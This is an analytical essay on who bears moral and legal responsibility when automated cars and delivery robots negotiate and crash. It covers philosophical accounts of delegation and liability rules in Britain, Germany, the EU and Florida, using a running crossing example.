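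Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 12 academic and six industry experts on automated vehicles about which reasons should count in the vehicles' decisions. The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons, from moral principles to moment-to-moment control. The experts also considered a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, with a passenger who might be late for a meeting. They consistently put safety first but were more flexible about obeying the law.

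The assistant in *MILD* ranks legal rules above everything else. A proxy built that way would stay behind the cyclist and give a safety or legal constraint as the reason, while one built on the experts' views might overtake and cite the passenger's schedule. Someone therefore has to choose which rules are fixed before the four sources can have a consistent meaning. The interviews are limited evidence for that choice, because they asked experts what cars should consider and did not sample ordinary passengers or cyclists.

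### What passengers want to be told

The best evidence on how people respond to these explanations comes from the CEMA study. Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 people to watch animated driving scenes and explain what the automated car did. They then asked 200 other people to rate the best of these human explanations alongside CEMA's. CEMA's scored about 3.3 out of 5, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers did not highlight CEMA's explanations, the difference was 0.22 and significant.

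The explanations had little effect on trust. People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations gave ratings 0.11 higher than people who answered beforehand, and trust was low in both groups. CEMA may have contributed little even to this small increase, since it produced on average fewer than two of the ten explanations each person saw for a scene. Several participants said they would prefer the cars to drive more cautiously. A passenger with that preference may learn from an explanation why the car took a risk to save time and still think it should have waited.

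Passengers may notice when an explanation omits something important. Wang and colleagues asked 20 drivers to rate advice from their assistant. In scenes where the danger was outside the car, the explanations scored 4.8 out of 5 for clarity when the assistant had all its information, but 2.0 when it had none about the road. The drivers rated how clearly the assistant gave its reasons, so these scores do not show how much detail people want.

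Jansen describes two options for what a proxy tells its user. With minimal disclosure, it reports only important deviations and safety-critical events. With reflective transparency, it also gives periodic summaries of its negotiations and trade-offs. Jansen leaves open whether people would rather not know the details as long as the results match their expectations. The CEMA and *MILD* studies cannot be used to answer this, because their participants rated explanations without having delegated their own journeys to a proxy.

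A hard stop followed by a collision would call for a report under either option. "Braked for a cyclist" would be short and true, but the passenger would not learn from it that her policy had contributed to the danger, and the policy is the only one of the four sources that she can directly change. "Your assertive setting made a hard stop more likely" would be more useful to her. The car's company might also prefer that message, because it leaves out the company's prediction, which added nearly twice as much risk as her policy did.

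## The view that responsibility stays with the people who delegate

A report on the car's decision can list the passenger's policy, the prediction about the cyclist and the agreement with the robot, but the van driver may still want to know which person is responsible for them. On one common view, people who hand a task to a machine remain responsible for how it does the task, even if they could not have predicted what it would do.

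The argument starts from the claim that a proxy is not a moral agent. *Moral zombies*, following the philosopher Gary Watson, describes moral agents as beings who govern themselves and are answerable to others. Many people also think that machines lack the intentions needed for responsibility and that praise and blame would mean nothing to them. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, however, notes growing doubts about how much free will matters to moral responsibility. If the proxy cannot be responsible, defenders of this view assign responsibility to the people it acts for, such as the passenger, and the people who shaped how it acts, such as its engineers.

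Defenders of this view need more than the premise that an automated proxy is not a moral agent. Matthias's office elevator is not a moral agent either, and he concluded that perhaps no one was responsible for what it had learned to do. They therefore have to explain why the passenger should answer for choices she did not make, and how her responsibility relates to the company's.

### Whose proxy it is

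Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the fact that it is often unclear which people an artificial agent acts for. It might act for a "low-level" agent, such as the individual user or the driver it replaces, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the behavior of many such machines.

The difference hardly matters when users and designers want the same conduct, as they sometimes do. If every passenger chose a selfish setting and all ended up worse off, they might welcome a common setting imposed by a regulator. Thoma argues that the two perspectives differ over risk. In her example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car carrying two people comes up from behind in the next lane. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

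| Choice | Chance of a fatal crash | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths, one encounter | Expected deaths, 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% | 1 | 0.003 | 300 |
| Change lanes | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 | 200 |

Thoma thinks that many drivers in a single encounter would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a manufacturer decides for the whole fleet, and staying in lane would lead to about 100 more deaths. Changing lanes has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250 people. The same caution therefore looks unreasonable as a policy for 100,000 encounters.

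This makes it harder to share responsibility between users and manufacturers. Holding a manufacturer responsible for the extra deaths may seem unfair if it builds cautious cars because users want them. But if it builds cars that minimise expected deaths, a user could be held responsible for a gamble she would have refused, which may also seem unfair.

The conflict may be smaller than Thoma suggests. The user of one car is also a pedestrian or passenger in the path of many others. If she is as likely as anyone else to be in each position, her risk of dying is lower when every car changes lanes, which gives her a reason to accept the manufacturer's policy. This argument is weaker for people whose chances differ. Someone who always travels by car would be safer if the cars stayed in lane.

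### Tracing conduct to the people who delegated

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, tries to explain why delegating makes people responsible. In one of her examples, Jacinta's self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket along a tree-lined street when striped shadows hide a child from the sensors for a few seconds. The car asks Jacinta to take over, but too late, and it hits the child even though nobody was clearly negligent.

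Porter distinguishes whether a harm is attributable to a person, so that others may fairly judge her for it, from whether she deserves blame. Her principal-proxy tracing principle concerns attributability: what a proxy brings about is as attributable to the people who decided to delegate to it as if they had acted themselves. In her account, that decision is made at three levels. Jacinta hands over the driving, regulators approve the car for this use, and developers set the goals and limits within which it drives.

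This view rests on three features of delegation: the principal sets the task in motion, the proxy takes the principal's place, and the principal authorises it to do so. Setting something in motion is not enough by itself, since a person who starts a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Losing control does not cancel the responsibility either, because handing over control is part of delegating.

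Porter answers the moral proxy problem by arguing that the car has two principals. It takes Jacinta's place on the road, but the way it makes decisions represents the developers, within limits set by the regulator. This may be enough to assign responsibility after a crash, but it does not help a developer who has to choose one attitude to risk beforehand. Thoma argues that this choice requires somebody to settle on a single perspective.

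On this view, people who delegate escape blame only if they were not negligent, considered moral questions such as who bears the risk, and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing it. Clearing a minefield would probably qualify, but convenience may not, so Jacinta could be to blame for a shopping trip even if she was careful. This standard seems too harsh, because few people would blame a careful driver for going shopping, and if the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, she exposed the child to less risk by delegating. Porter argues that being hurt by a machine that no human controls is a different kind of harm, but most pedestrians would presumably still prefer the lower risk.

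At the crossing, Porter's principle would treat the passenger as if she had approached briskly herself, and the delivery company as if its courier had waved the car through. Others could fairly judge both, although most people would think the courier was being polite. But Porter asks about harm that a machine causes directly, and neither proxy hit anyone. The robot stood still, so applying her principle to it is a considerable stretch.

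### Keeping a person in control

Porter's principle applies even when nobody could have intervened. Meaningful human control, the theory behind Suryana and colleagues' scoring method, instead calls for designers to keep people involved. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out its two conditions in 2018: tracking, which means following human reasons, and tracing, which means having a link to a responsible person. In automated driving, the relevant reasons range from moral and strategic to tactical and operational, according to *CARE Drive* (2026).

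In the crossing case, it is doubtful that responsibility can be traced back to the passenger's choice of settings. She may not have understood what the settings did, even if she knew that others would hold her responsible for them.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied whether drivers feel this kind of control. They recruited 24 students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, from Delft University of Technology. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. Each drove once manually and eight times with automated steering.

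On four of the automated drives, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, which is called haptic shared control. On the other four, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied enough force and resumed after the driver relaxed. On all eight, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened.

Participants rated each drive on questions such as whether they felt in control, understood by the car and responsible. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and people's driving but confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the automation steered against each other. Drivers reacted to the failures sooner under shared control, but later reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Neither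 how often drivers took over nor how far they departed from the car's planned path predicted how responsible they felt.

In written answers, some participants said they felt more responsible when they had to supervise the car or did not trust it. Some felt less responsible on monotonous stretches, or when the steering forced them into a move.

George and colleagues present these results as preliminary because the sample was small and the participants were similar. The results are still a reason not to rely on people's feelings when checking for meaningful human control. The automation followed a pre-recorded path and could not understand anyone, yet drivers felt more or less understood depending on how the steering wheel behaved. The study is weaker evidence about the passenger at the crossing, who had given the car a policy and was not supervising its steering.

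### Tracing the Tempe crash

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) traces responsibility through an organisation after a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a highway. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each change erased the information about the pedestrian's path. As a result, the software could not predict where the pedestrian was going and warned the safety driver too late. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

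The researchers drew a diagram linking each person, organisation and AI system to its tasks, and to things those tasks produced, such as the collision warning. They then labelled failed tasks with words such as "late" or "insufficient", and added causal, moral or legal responsibility where the accident report and court case supported it. The table lists some of the contributing causes they identified.

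| Contributing cause | Who had the role | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | Safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Limited monitoring of the safety driver | Uber | Not tested |
| Inadequate risk analysis | Uber | Not tested |
| Deactivated automatic braking | Uber | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | Not tested |
| Lack of government oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None |
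| Crossing the road illegally | Pedestrian | None |

*Adapted from Ryan and colleagues.*

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the civil case out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues warn that a human operator can become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for a machine's output that she did not create and may not understand. Their diagram makes this easier to see by connecting the driver's late reaction to the late warning and to the company's failure to monitor her attention, though it does not excuse her distraction.

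The diagram is less convincing about the company's moral responsibility. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but treat the inadequate risk analysis only as a cause, because pressure on staff may have made it involuntary. That could excuse individual employees, but it is a poor excuse for the company, since part of the problem was that staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.

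The diagram also leaves out the pedestrian, because the pedestrian had no task in developing or operating the system. A diagram of the crossing drawn the same way would omit the cyclist and the van driver, so it could trace the proxies' conduct to their principals but not explain the whole crash.

### When everyone delegated reasonably

The Tempe crash involved one automated vehicle, one main company and an operator with a defined job. The passenger at the crossing had only chosen a setting. She could probably foresee a faster ride, but not that her car would agree with a robot to go first, wrongly predict that a cyclist would yield and then stop in front of a van. Another passenger might choose the same setting on the same day and never meet a cyclist.

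A defender of this view can reply that people are often responsible for accidents whose details they could not foresee. A speeding driver, for example, is responsible for hitting someone even though she did not know whom she would hit. This reply is strong if the passenger knew that the "assertive" setting made hard stops more likely, but weak if the company described the setting as a matter of comfort.

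Thoma discusses a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to hold all users of a type of machine collectively responsible, because luck partly determines which of them ends up in a crash. Everyone who used the assertive setting might then contribute to the cost of the crashes it caused. This would be fairer to the unlucky passenger, though it would not by itself give anyone a reason to improve the setting.

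The objection is stronger when there are several principals. Suppose the delivery company had told its robot to give way whenever the delay would be short, and the passenger had asked for assertiveness only in light traffic. Both policies sound considerate, and each might have been harmless if the other proxy had behaved differently. With Porter's principle, we can trace each proxy's conduct to its principals, but none of them chose the combination that led to the crash.

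*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the related practical problem that the networks that develop automated cars are often complex and have no clear hierarchy, which makes it difficult to determine in advance who is in command. When two proxies negotiate, they connect two such networks, possibly for only a few seconds.

### Nobody, too many people, or the whole network

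Matthias would see a possible responsibility gap here, but Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the trouble with AI is too many responsible people. By responsibility he means moral answerability, where others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify what she did. In his view, a person is answerable for harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who blamelessly runs over a child but would show disrespect if he walked away as though it had nothing to do with him.

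In one of Kiener's cases, Carol has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The software and the tyres together cause the car to crash. Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash. Contributing more can only strengthen a person's duty to answer, or make it appropriate to ask that person first.

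Kiener sees a dilemma in this. Holding everybody answerable is impractical, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that it would be fair to hold somebody answerable if they volunteered. The dilemma may be less severe than he thinks, because he already accepts that larger contributors could answer first. But an investigator would then need to measure the contributions, and the robot's share of the crossing has already ranged from zero to a quarter.

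Taddeo and Floridi, whom Thoma quotes, write that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility". Floridi calls this responsibility faultless because it does not require that any contributor meant harm or was careless. Coeckelbergh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, finds the concept of distributed responsibility attractive but objects that it leaves open how to distribute the responsibility. He mentions Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist comments after interacting with Twitter users. One analysis assigned responsibility mainly to the designers, the developers and those who decided to release it, but Coeckelbergh is not sure why the users should be much less responsible.

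| View | The passenger | The delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may be responsible (Matthias) | Not responsible for what the car had learned, if she could not predict it | Not responsible if the robot had learned when to give way and the company could not predict it |
| Many people are answerable (Kiener) | Must explain why she chose the assertive setting | Must explain why its robot gave way, if this contributed to the crash |
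| The network is responsible without individual fault (Floridi) | Shares responsibility even if her choice was reasonable | Shares responsibility even if its instructions were reasonable |

The delivery company's position under Kiener's view is less certain than the passenger's, because theories of causation differ on whether the robot caused the outcome. The robot's wait was a cause under the simple counterfactual test. But if causing something means transferring energy to it, a robot that stood still seems to have caused nothing.

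Kiener's view is the most plausible of the three for the immediate aftermath, because the van driver can ask for an explanation before anyone has established fault. Kiener doubts that people would still need blame if they had a fair system for holding each other answerable, but the view is less satisfying once the van driver has a repair bill, which an honest explanation does not pay. The passenger also could not explain much beyond why she wanted to arrive sooner, because only the two companies have the records that might show why her car went first.

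## The view that a company should answer first

An injured van driver needs compensation but cannot easily find out whether the car's software, the robot's instructions or the cyclist's riding contributed most to the crash. Legislators can spare the driver that investigation by deciding in advance who pays first, usually a company or its insurer. That payer can then try to recover some of the money from anyone else who is liable.

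The main argument for making a company answer first is practical. *The road ahead*, an article on British legislation by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that making the insurer pay first saves victims a long and costly claim against a manufacturer. The companies hold the logs, can afford experts and deal with many crashes, so they are better placed than victims to argue about each party's share of responsibility. An insurer can also spread the cost over everyone who pays premiums, which is close to the proposal that all users of the assertive setting should share the cost of its crashes.

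Companies can also often do more than users to prevent the next crash. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply US law to systems of several language-model agents. They describe an economic argument for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, and note that users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect. At the crossing, the passenger could have chosen a gentler setting, but only the company could have improved the car's prediction about the cyclist.

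Five legal terms are useful for following what happens to the money.

| Term | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Someone has to pay for harm even without having been careless | The car's insurer might have to pay the van driver although the car had good reason to brake |
| Product liability | The maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm that the defect causes | The car's maker might have to pay if its software was unacceptably bad at predicting cyclists |
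| Joint and several liability | The victim can claim the whole loss from any one of several liable parties | If the makers of the car and the robot are both liable, the van driver can collect everything from either |
| Contribution | A party that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others | The car's maker could then claim part of the money from the robot's maker |
| Comparative fault | A court reduces or divides compensation according to each party's fault | The van driver might receive less because of following too closely |

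### Great Britain: the insurer pays first

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes an automated vehicle's insurer liable for injuries and most property damage if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The legal scholar Goudkamp describes this as strict liability and says it took effect on 21 April 2021.

The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, so the van driver could claim from the car's insurer without proving that the software was defective or that the car broke a driving rule. Hogan Lovells write that a claimant must prove that the vehicle was "at fault", but the Act refers only to causing the accident. This difference could decide the van driver's claim, because the car's hard stop was plainly one of the causes even though the car is blameless under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

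A court would reduce the compensation if the van driver had been negligent. To let the court compare the driver's negligence with the car's behaviour, the 2018 Act treats that behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The court would then have to weigh the driver's tailgating against the insurer's notional fault, even though the car may have done nothing wrong, and the Act gives no formula for this.

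Once the insurer has settled with the van driver, it can claim from anyone else who was liable to the driver. That might be the car's maker or, if she rode negligently, the cyclist. Human road users may therefore still end up paying even when a company pays first. The 2018 Act also leaves everyone else's liability intact, so a victim can still sue the maker. Gabison and Xian therefore overstate the effect of the British legislation when they describe it as shielding AI providers from liability.

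The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes certain companies answerable to the government. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that it continues to drive safely and legally. On journeys that don't require someone in the vehicle who could take over, a licensed operator can be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Both the entity and the operator must have a good reputation and sound finances.

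According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will be able to order these companies to provide redress if they breach a requirement and road users suffer loss, "inconvenience" or "annoyance". This could matter for joint outcomes that are not crashes. If badly designed negotiation between proxies regularly blocked a crossing, the people delayed would have no injury or damage for an insurer to compensate, but the government might still be able to order redress.

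The 2024 Act also protects the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control of the car but is not controlling it. She commits no offence because of the way the car drives itself. She loses this protection if the car asks her to take over and she does not do so within the time allowed, or if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. For other purposes she still counts as the driver, but the law treats her as having caused something the car did only if she in fact caused it. It is unclear how a court would apply that rule to a passenger whose setting made the car approach briskly. The protection covers only offences, so it would not stop the insurer from claiming against her if she had been negligent.

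### The careful and competent driver

The 2024 Act calls for principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026. Its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that the "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. The draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other road users, and sets no target for crashes.

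People in the department's research workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, which is based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Even that standard would help more in deciding whether to allow a car on the road than in dividing the cost of a crash. A court could use it to decide that the car should have expected the cyclist to speed up, but not to work out how much of the van driver's loss followed from that mistake.

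Little of the 2024 scheme is working yet. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would submit the final principles for approval in 2027. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until those principles take effect. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, a trade association that supports the proposed standard, expects a consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year.

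Automated taxis are already carrying passengers in London, with safety drivers behind the wheel. The law firm Anthony Gold reports in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that Uber and the developer Wayve began the service on 3 September, and that the government plans to have the full regulations in place in late 2027. The firm doubts that the 2018 Act applies to these taxis, because a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. If that is right, the Act's simpler route to compensation would open only once the taxis run without safety drivers. Until then, someone injured by a London robotaxi may have to work out whether the safety driver, the manufacturer or the developer was to blame, and sue them.

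### Germany: the keeper pays first

In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable for injury or damage that arises from the vehicle's operation, except in events such as natural disasters. The keeper is normally the person or company that runs the vehicle and pays for its upkeep. The autonomous driving law that took effect in July 2021 kept this rule for cars that drive themselves in approved areas. It also requires a human "technical supervisor", who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor's liability too. The keeper's strict liability for an autonomous car is limited to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage per accident.

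A pedestrian hurt in the crash could claim the whole loss from the car's keeper without knowing anything about the car's software. The van driver's position is weaker because the van is also a motor vehicle, so its keeper is strictly liable too. German law divides a loss between keepers mainly according to how far each vehicle caused it, so a court would have to consider those shares as soon as the van's keeper claimed for repairs. The robot's legal status is less certain, because a machine that travels on the pavement may not count as a motor vehicle.

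Keeper liability also does not always make a company answer first. A ride-sharing firm would be the keeper of its own fleet, but a passenger who owned her automated car would normally be its keeper, and would depend on her insurer to pay.

### The European Union: makers of defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers chiefly responsible for paying compensation. It applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so two identical cars could fall under different rules.

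The Directive works through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany had taken significant steps, while Spain was at an early stage. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that the Irish government had still not published a draft law by 4 December.

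Under the Directive, software is a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it. A car's maker could therefore be liable for software that was safe by itself but became dangerous when other companies' robots gave way to the car, if the maker should have expected this.

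These rules also deal with part of the problem Matthias raised with his elevator example. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software it still controlled. But it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so harm from some unpredictable behaviour might go uncompensated.

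The van driver has no access to the car's records, and several rules make up for this. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply with the order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

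If the makers of the car and the robot are both liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. The cyclist's contribution to the crash does not reduce what they owe the van driver, although a court may reduce the amount for the van driver's own fault. The Directive also has gaps that would matter to a working driver, since it compensates only people, not companies, and does not cover property used exclusively for work. The table applies the three systems to the crossing, assuming that each covers the car and that the car needed no human supervision.

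| Loss | Great Britain | Germany | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van driver's injury | Car's insurer, less a reduction if the driver was negligent | Car's keeper, less a reduction for the van's part in the crash | Makers of any defective product, perhaps less a reduction |
| Repairs to a van used only for work | Car's insurer, with the same reduction | Car's keeper, with the same reduction | No claim |
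| Passenger's injury | Car's insurer | Car's keeper, unless she is the keeper | Makers of any defective product |

When proxies interact, the greatest difficulty is having to find a defect. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa argue in *Mind the Gaps* (2025) that people may reasonably expect an automated vehicle to be as safe as a careful human doing the same task. If a careful human would also have expected the cyclist to yield, the car may have been safe enough despite its wrong prediction. The robot, which only waited, may have been safe enough too. Their combined behaviour could still lead to a crash, for which no maker would owe anything under the Directive, although a British insurer or German keeper would have to pay.

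### What became of the AI Liability Directive

A delivery company that bought its robot from another firm would generally not be a maker under the Product Liability Directive, so a victim would have to rely on national rules about fault. The AI Liability Directive was meant to make such claims easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was sufficient. However, the AI Act mainly imposes safety and transparency duties and does not give the van driver a claim for compensation.

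Italy has adopted its own rules. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against liability insurers. The result of a claim against the delivery company could therefore depend on which country the crossing was in.

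### How a Florida jury divided the fault

In the United States, a jury sometimes has to assign percentages of fault to a person and an automated system. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was reaching for his dropped phone when the car ran through a junction. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

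In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company owed about $243 million in total and said it would appeal.

The driver had settled separately and was not on trial, but the jury could still assign him most of the fault. In Florida, a defendant generally owes only its own percentage of the compensation, so the victims could not collect the driver's two-thirds from Tesla. Under joint and several liability, they could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla and left it to pursue the driver for his share. The rule therefore determines whether the victims or the other parties at fault bear the loss when one party cannot pay.

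The case shows that a court can divide fault between a person and an automated system without a formula, but it applies only partly to the crossing. Autopilot required the driver to keep watching the road, and no other automated system was negotiating with it. A jury that can compare a distracted driver with a poorly designed assistance system may still find it hard to compare two companies' proxies that each made a reasonable concession. The punitive damages were also meant to punish Tesla rather than reflect its causal share, so the total it owed is a poor measure of how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

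### Whether one payer weakens the others' incentives

If the car's insurer always pays, the delivery company may have little reason to improve its robot. Gabison and Xian argue that when one agent, an orchestrator, assigns tasks to others, making only the orchestrator liable gives no incentive to improve the agents below it. The car does not direct the robot, but the same reasoning applies to any proxy whose company expects somebody else to pay.

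Suppose, using invented figures, that crashes like the one at the crossing happen once in 100,000 encounters between a car and a robot and cost £40,000 each. The delivery company could halve the number of crashes by making its robots signal more clearly what they will do, at a cost of £8,000 per 100,000 encounters. This would save £20,000 over the same number of encounters, so it is clearly worth doing.

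| Delivery company's share of the loss | What it saves | What the improvement costs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | £8,000 |
| 25% | £5,000 | £8,000 |
| 40% | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 100% | £20,000 | £8,000 |

Under Mu and Najib's definition, the robot's Shapley share is a quarter of each loss. Even if the car's insurer could recover that much, the delivery company would save money by doing nothing. A fair share of past losses can therefore be too small to encourage a worthwhile improvement. Raising everyone's share of a single crash would not solve this, because the shares together cannot exceed the loss unless the companies also pay fines.

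The car's insurer would itself have a reason to pay the £8,000 for the improvement, since it would save at least £15,000. Gabison and Xian suggest this sort of bargain, in which companies allocate risks by contract once legislators have made clear who is initially liable. But the insurer would have to know that the robots' announcements were the problem, and to negotiate with every delivery company whose robots its cars meet. A regulator that could order the improvement directly might be cheaper.

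The incentive objection is stronger against a system with one permanent payer than against one that only determines who pays first. In all three European systems, the first payer can try to recover money from others. How much this weakens the objection depends on whether such claims succeed.

### Claims between companies

Attribution becomes difficult again once the victim has been paid. A British insurer can recover money from the delivery company only if the company was itself liable to the van driver. The insurer would probably have to prove negligence, and it is hard to see why the company would be negligent if its robot was waiting at a crossing. The insurer might then bear the robot's whole share of the loss, even if every causal method attributed part of the outcome to the robot.

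The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and has not changed the law. Strict product liability would let an insurer claim against the developer of a defective prediction system without proving that the developer had been careless.

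The EU Directive makes some of these claims easier. An insurer that takes over the victim's legal rights can bring the victim's claim, and may benefit from the same rules on disclosure and presumptions. But if the car's maker pays and then claims from the robot's maker, national law governs its claim. The presumptions exist to help injured people, so it would be odd to apply them to a claim between two companies with good engineers. The Directive also allows a car's maker to agree in advance not to recover money from a small company that supplied defective software. This helps small suppliers stay in business but removes one of their reasons to be careful.

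Gabison and Xian expect courts to avoid dividing liability by contribution when several agents cause harm, because each agent's contribution is hard to estimate. If the causes cannot be separated, they write, US courts revert to joint and several liability. They recommend contracts between the parties to avoid this uncertainty. Such contracts are easier to arrange within one company's supply chain than between two proxies that meet for a few seconds, although the operator of a negotiation network could require every member to accept a standard division of costs. Their analysis relies on existing law and hypothetical cases, so it cannot show how often such disputes would arise or what they would cost.

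Companies are still better able than an injured van driver to pursue this dispute, since they can compare logs and wait for a result. But it may not be worth pursuing over a single crash. The robot's causal share ranged from zero to a quarter, so on a £40,000 loss the two sides would be disputing at most £10,000, and they could easily spend more than that on experts. They would do better to investigate many similar crashes together, which would spread the cost and might reveal whether the robots' behaviour was making such crashes more common.

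## Whether an agreement between proxies moves responsibility

The car's insurer would have a much simpler claim against the delivery company if the robot had agreed to wait and then driven out. In the original crossing the robot kept to its agreement with the car, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that agreement should affect responsibility at all.

On one view, a proxy that accepts a plan takes on a duty to keep it, because others will rely on it. The car approached at 8 m/s partly because the robot had agreed to wait. On the opposing view, agreements do not change anyone's duties on the road. A driver still has to look when somebody waves her through a junction. The cyclist, moreover, never accepted the plan and could not have known about it.

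One view mainly concerns what the two companies owe each other and the other what both owe everyone else, so they conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about how far a proxy may rely on a promise when deciding how much room to leave.

### How vehicles agree on a manoeuvre

The European standards body ETSI describes a service for such agreements in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024). Vehicles can share their status, share their intentions, seek an agreement or follow a prescribed manoeuvre. At the crossing, an exchange that seeks an agreement might go like this:

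1. **Request.** The car asks to cross first and sends its planned path and timing.
2. **Offer.** The robot replies that it can wait for five seconds.
3. **Acceptance.** The car accepts, so both proxies now have the same plan.
4. **Execution.** Each proxy follows the plan and reports its progress.
5. **Cancellation.** Either proxy withdraws if it can no longer keep to the plan.

Vehicles that use these systems already broadcast their position and speed. ETSI suggests treating those broadcasts as an implicit acknowledgement, since they show whether a vehicle is carrying out the agreed manoeuvre.

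The American engineering body SAE has published a standard, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), which defines protocols and messages for these exchanges between vehicles, whereas ETSI's document is only preparatory work for a standard. A British standards catalogue lists the 2023 edition as current. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), who designed a reference model for the stages of coordination, point out that manoeuvres also affect nearby traffic outside the agreement.

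ETSI's study has clauses on functional safety, security and minimum performance, but none on who is responsible if a vehicle breaks an agreement. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2021) comes slightly closer, stating that nothing in it is meant to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. This somewhat supports the view that road duties stay the same, because a car that can drive safely without promises should not need them to justify leaving less room. But the statement only limits what readers should infer from the definitions, and does not allocate liability.

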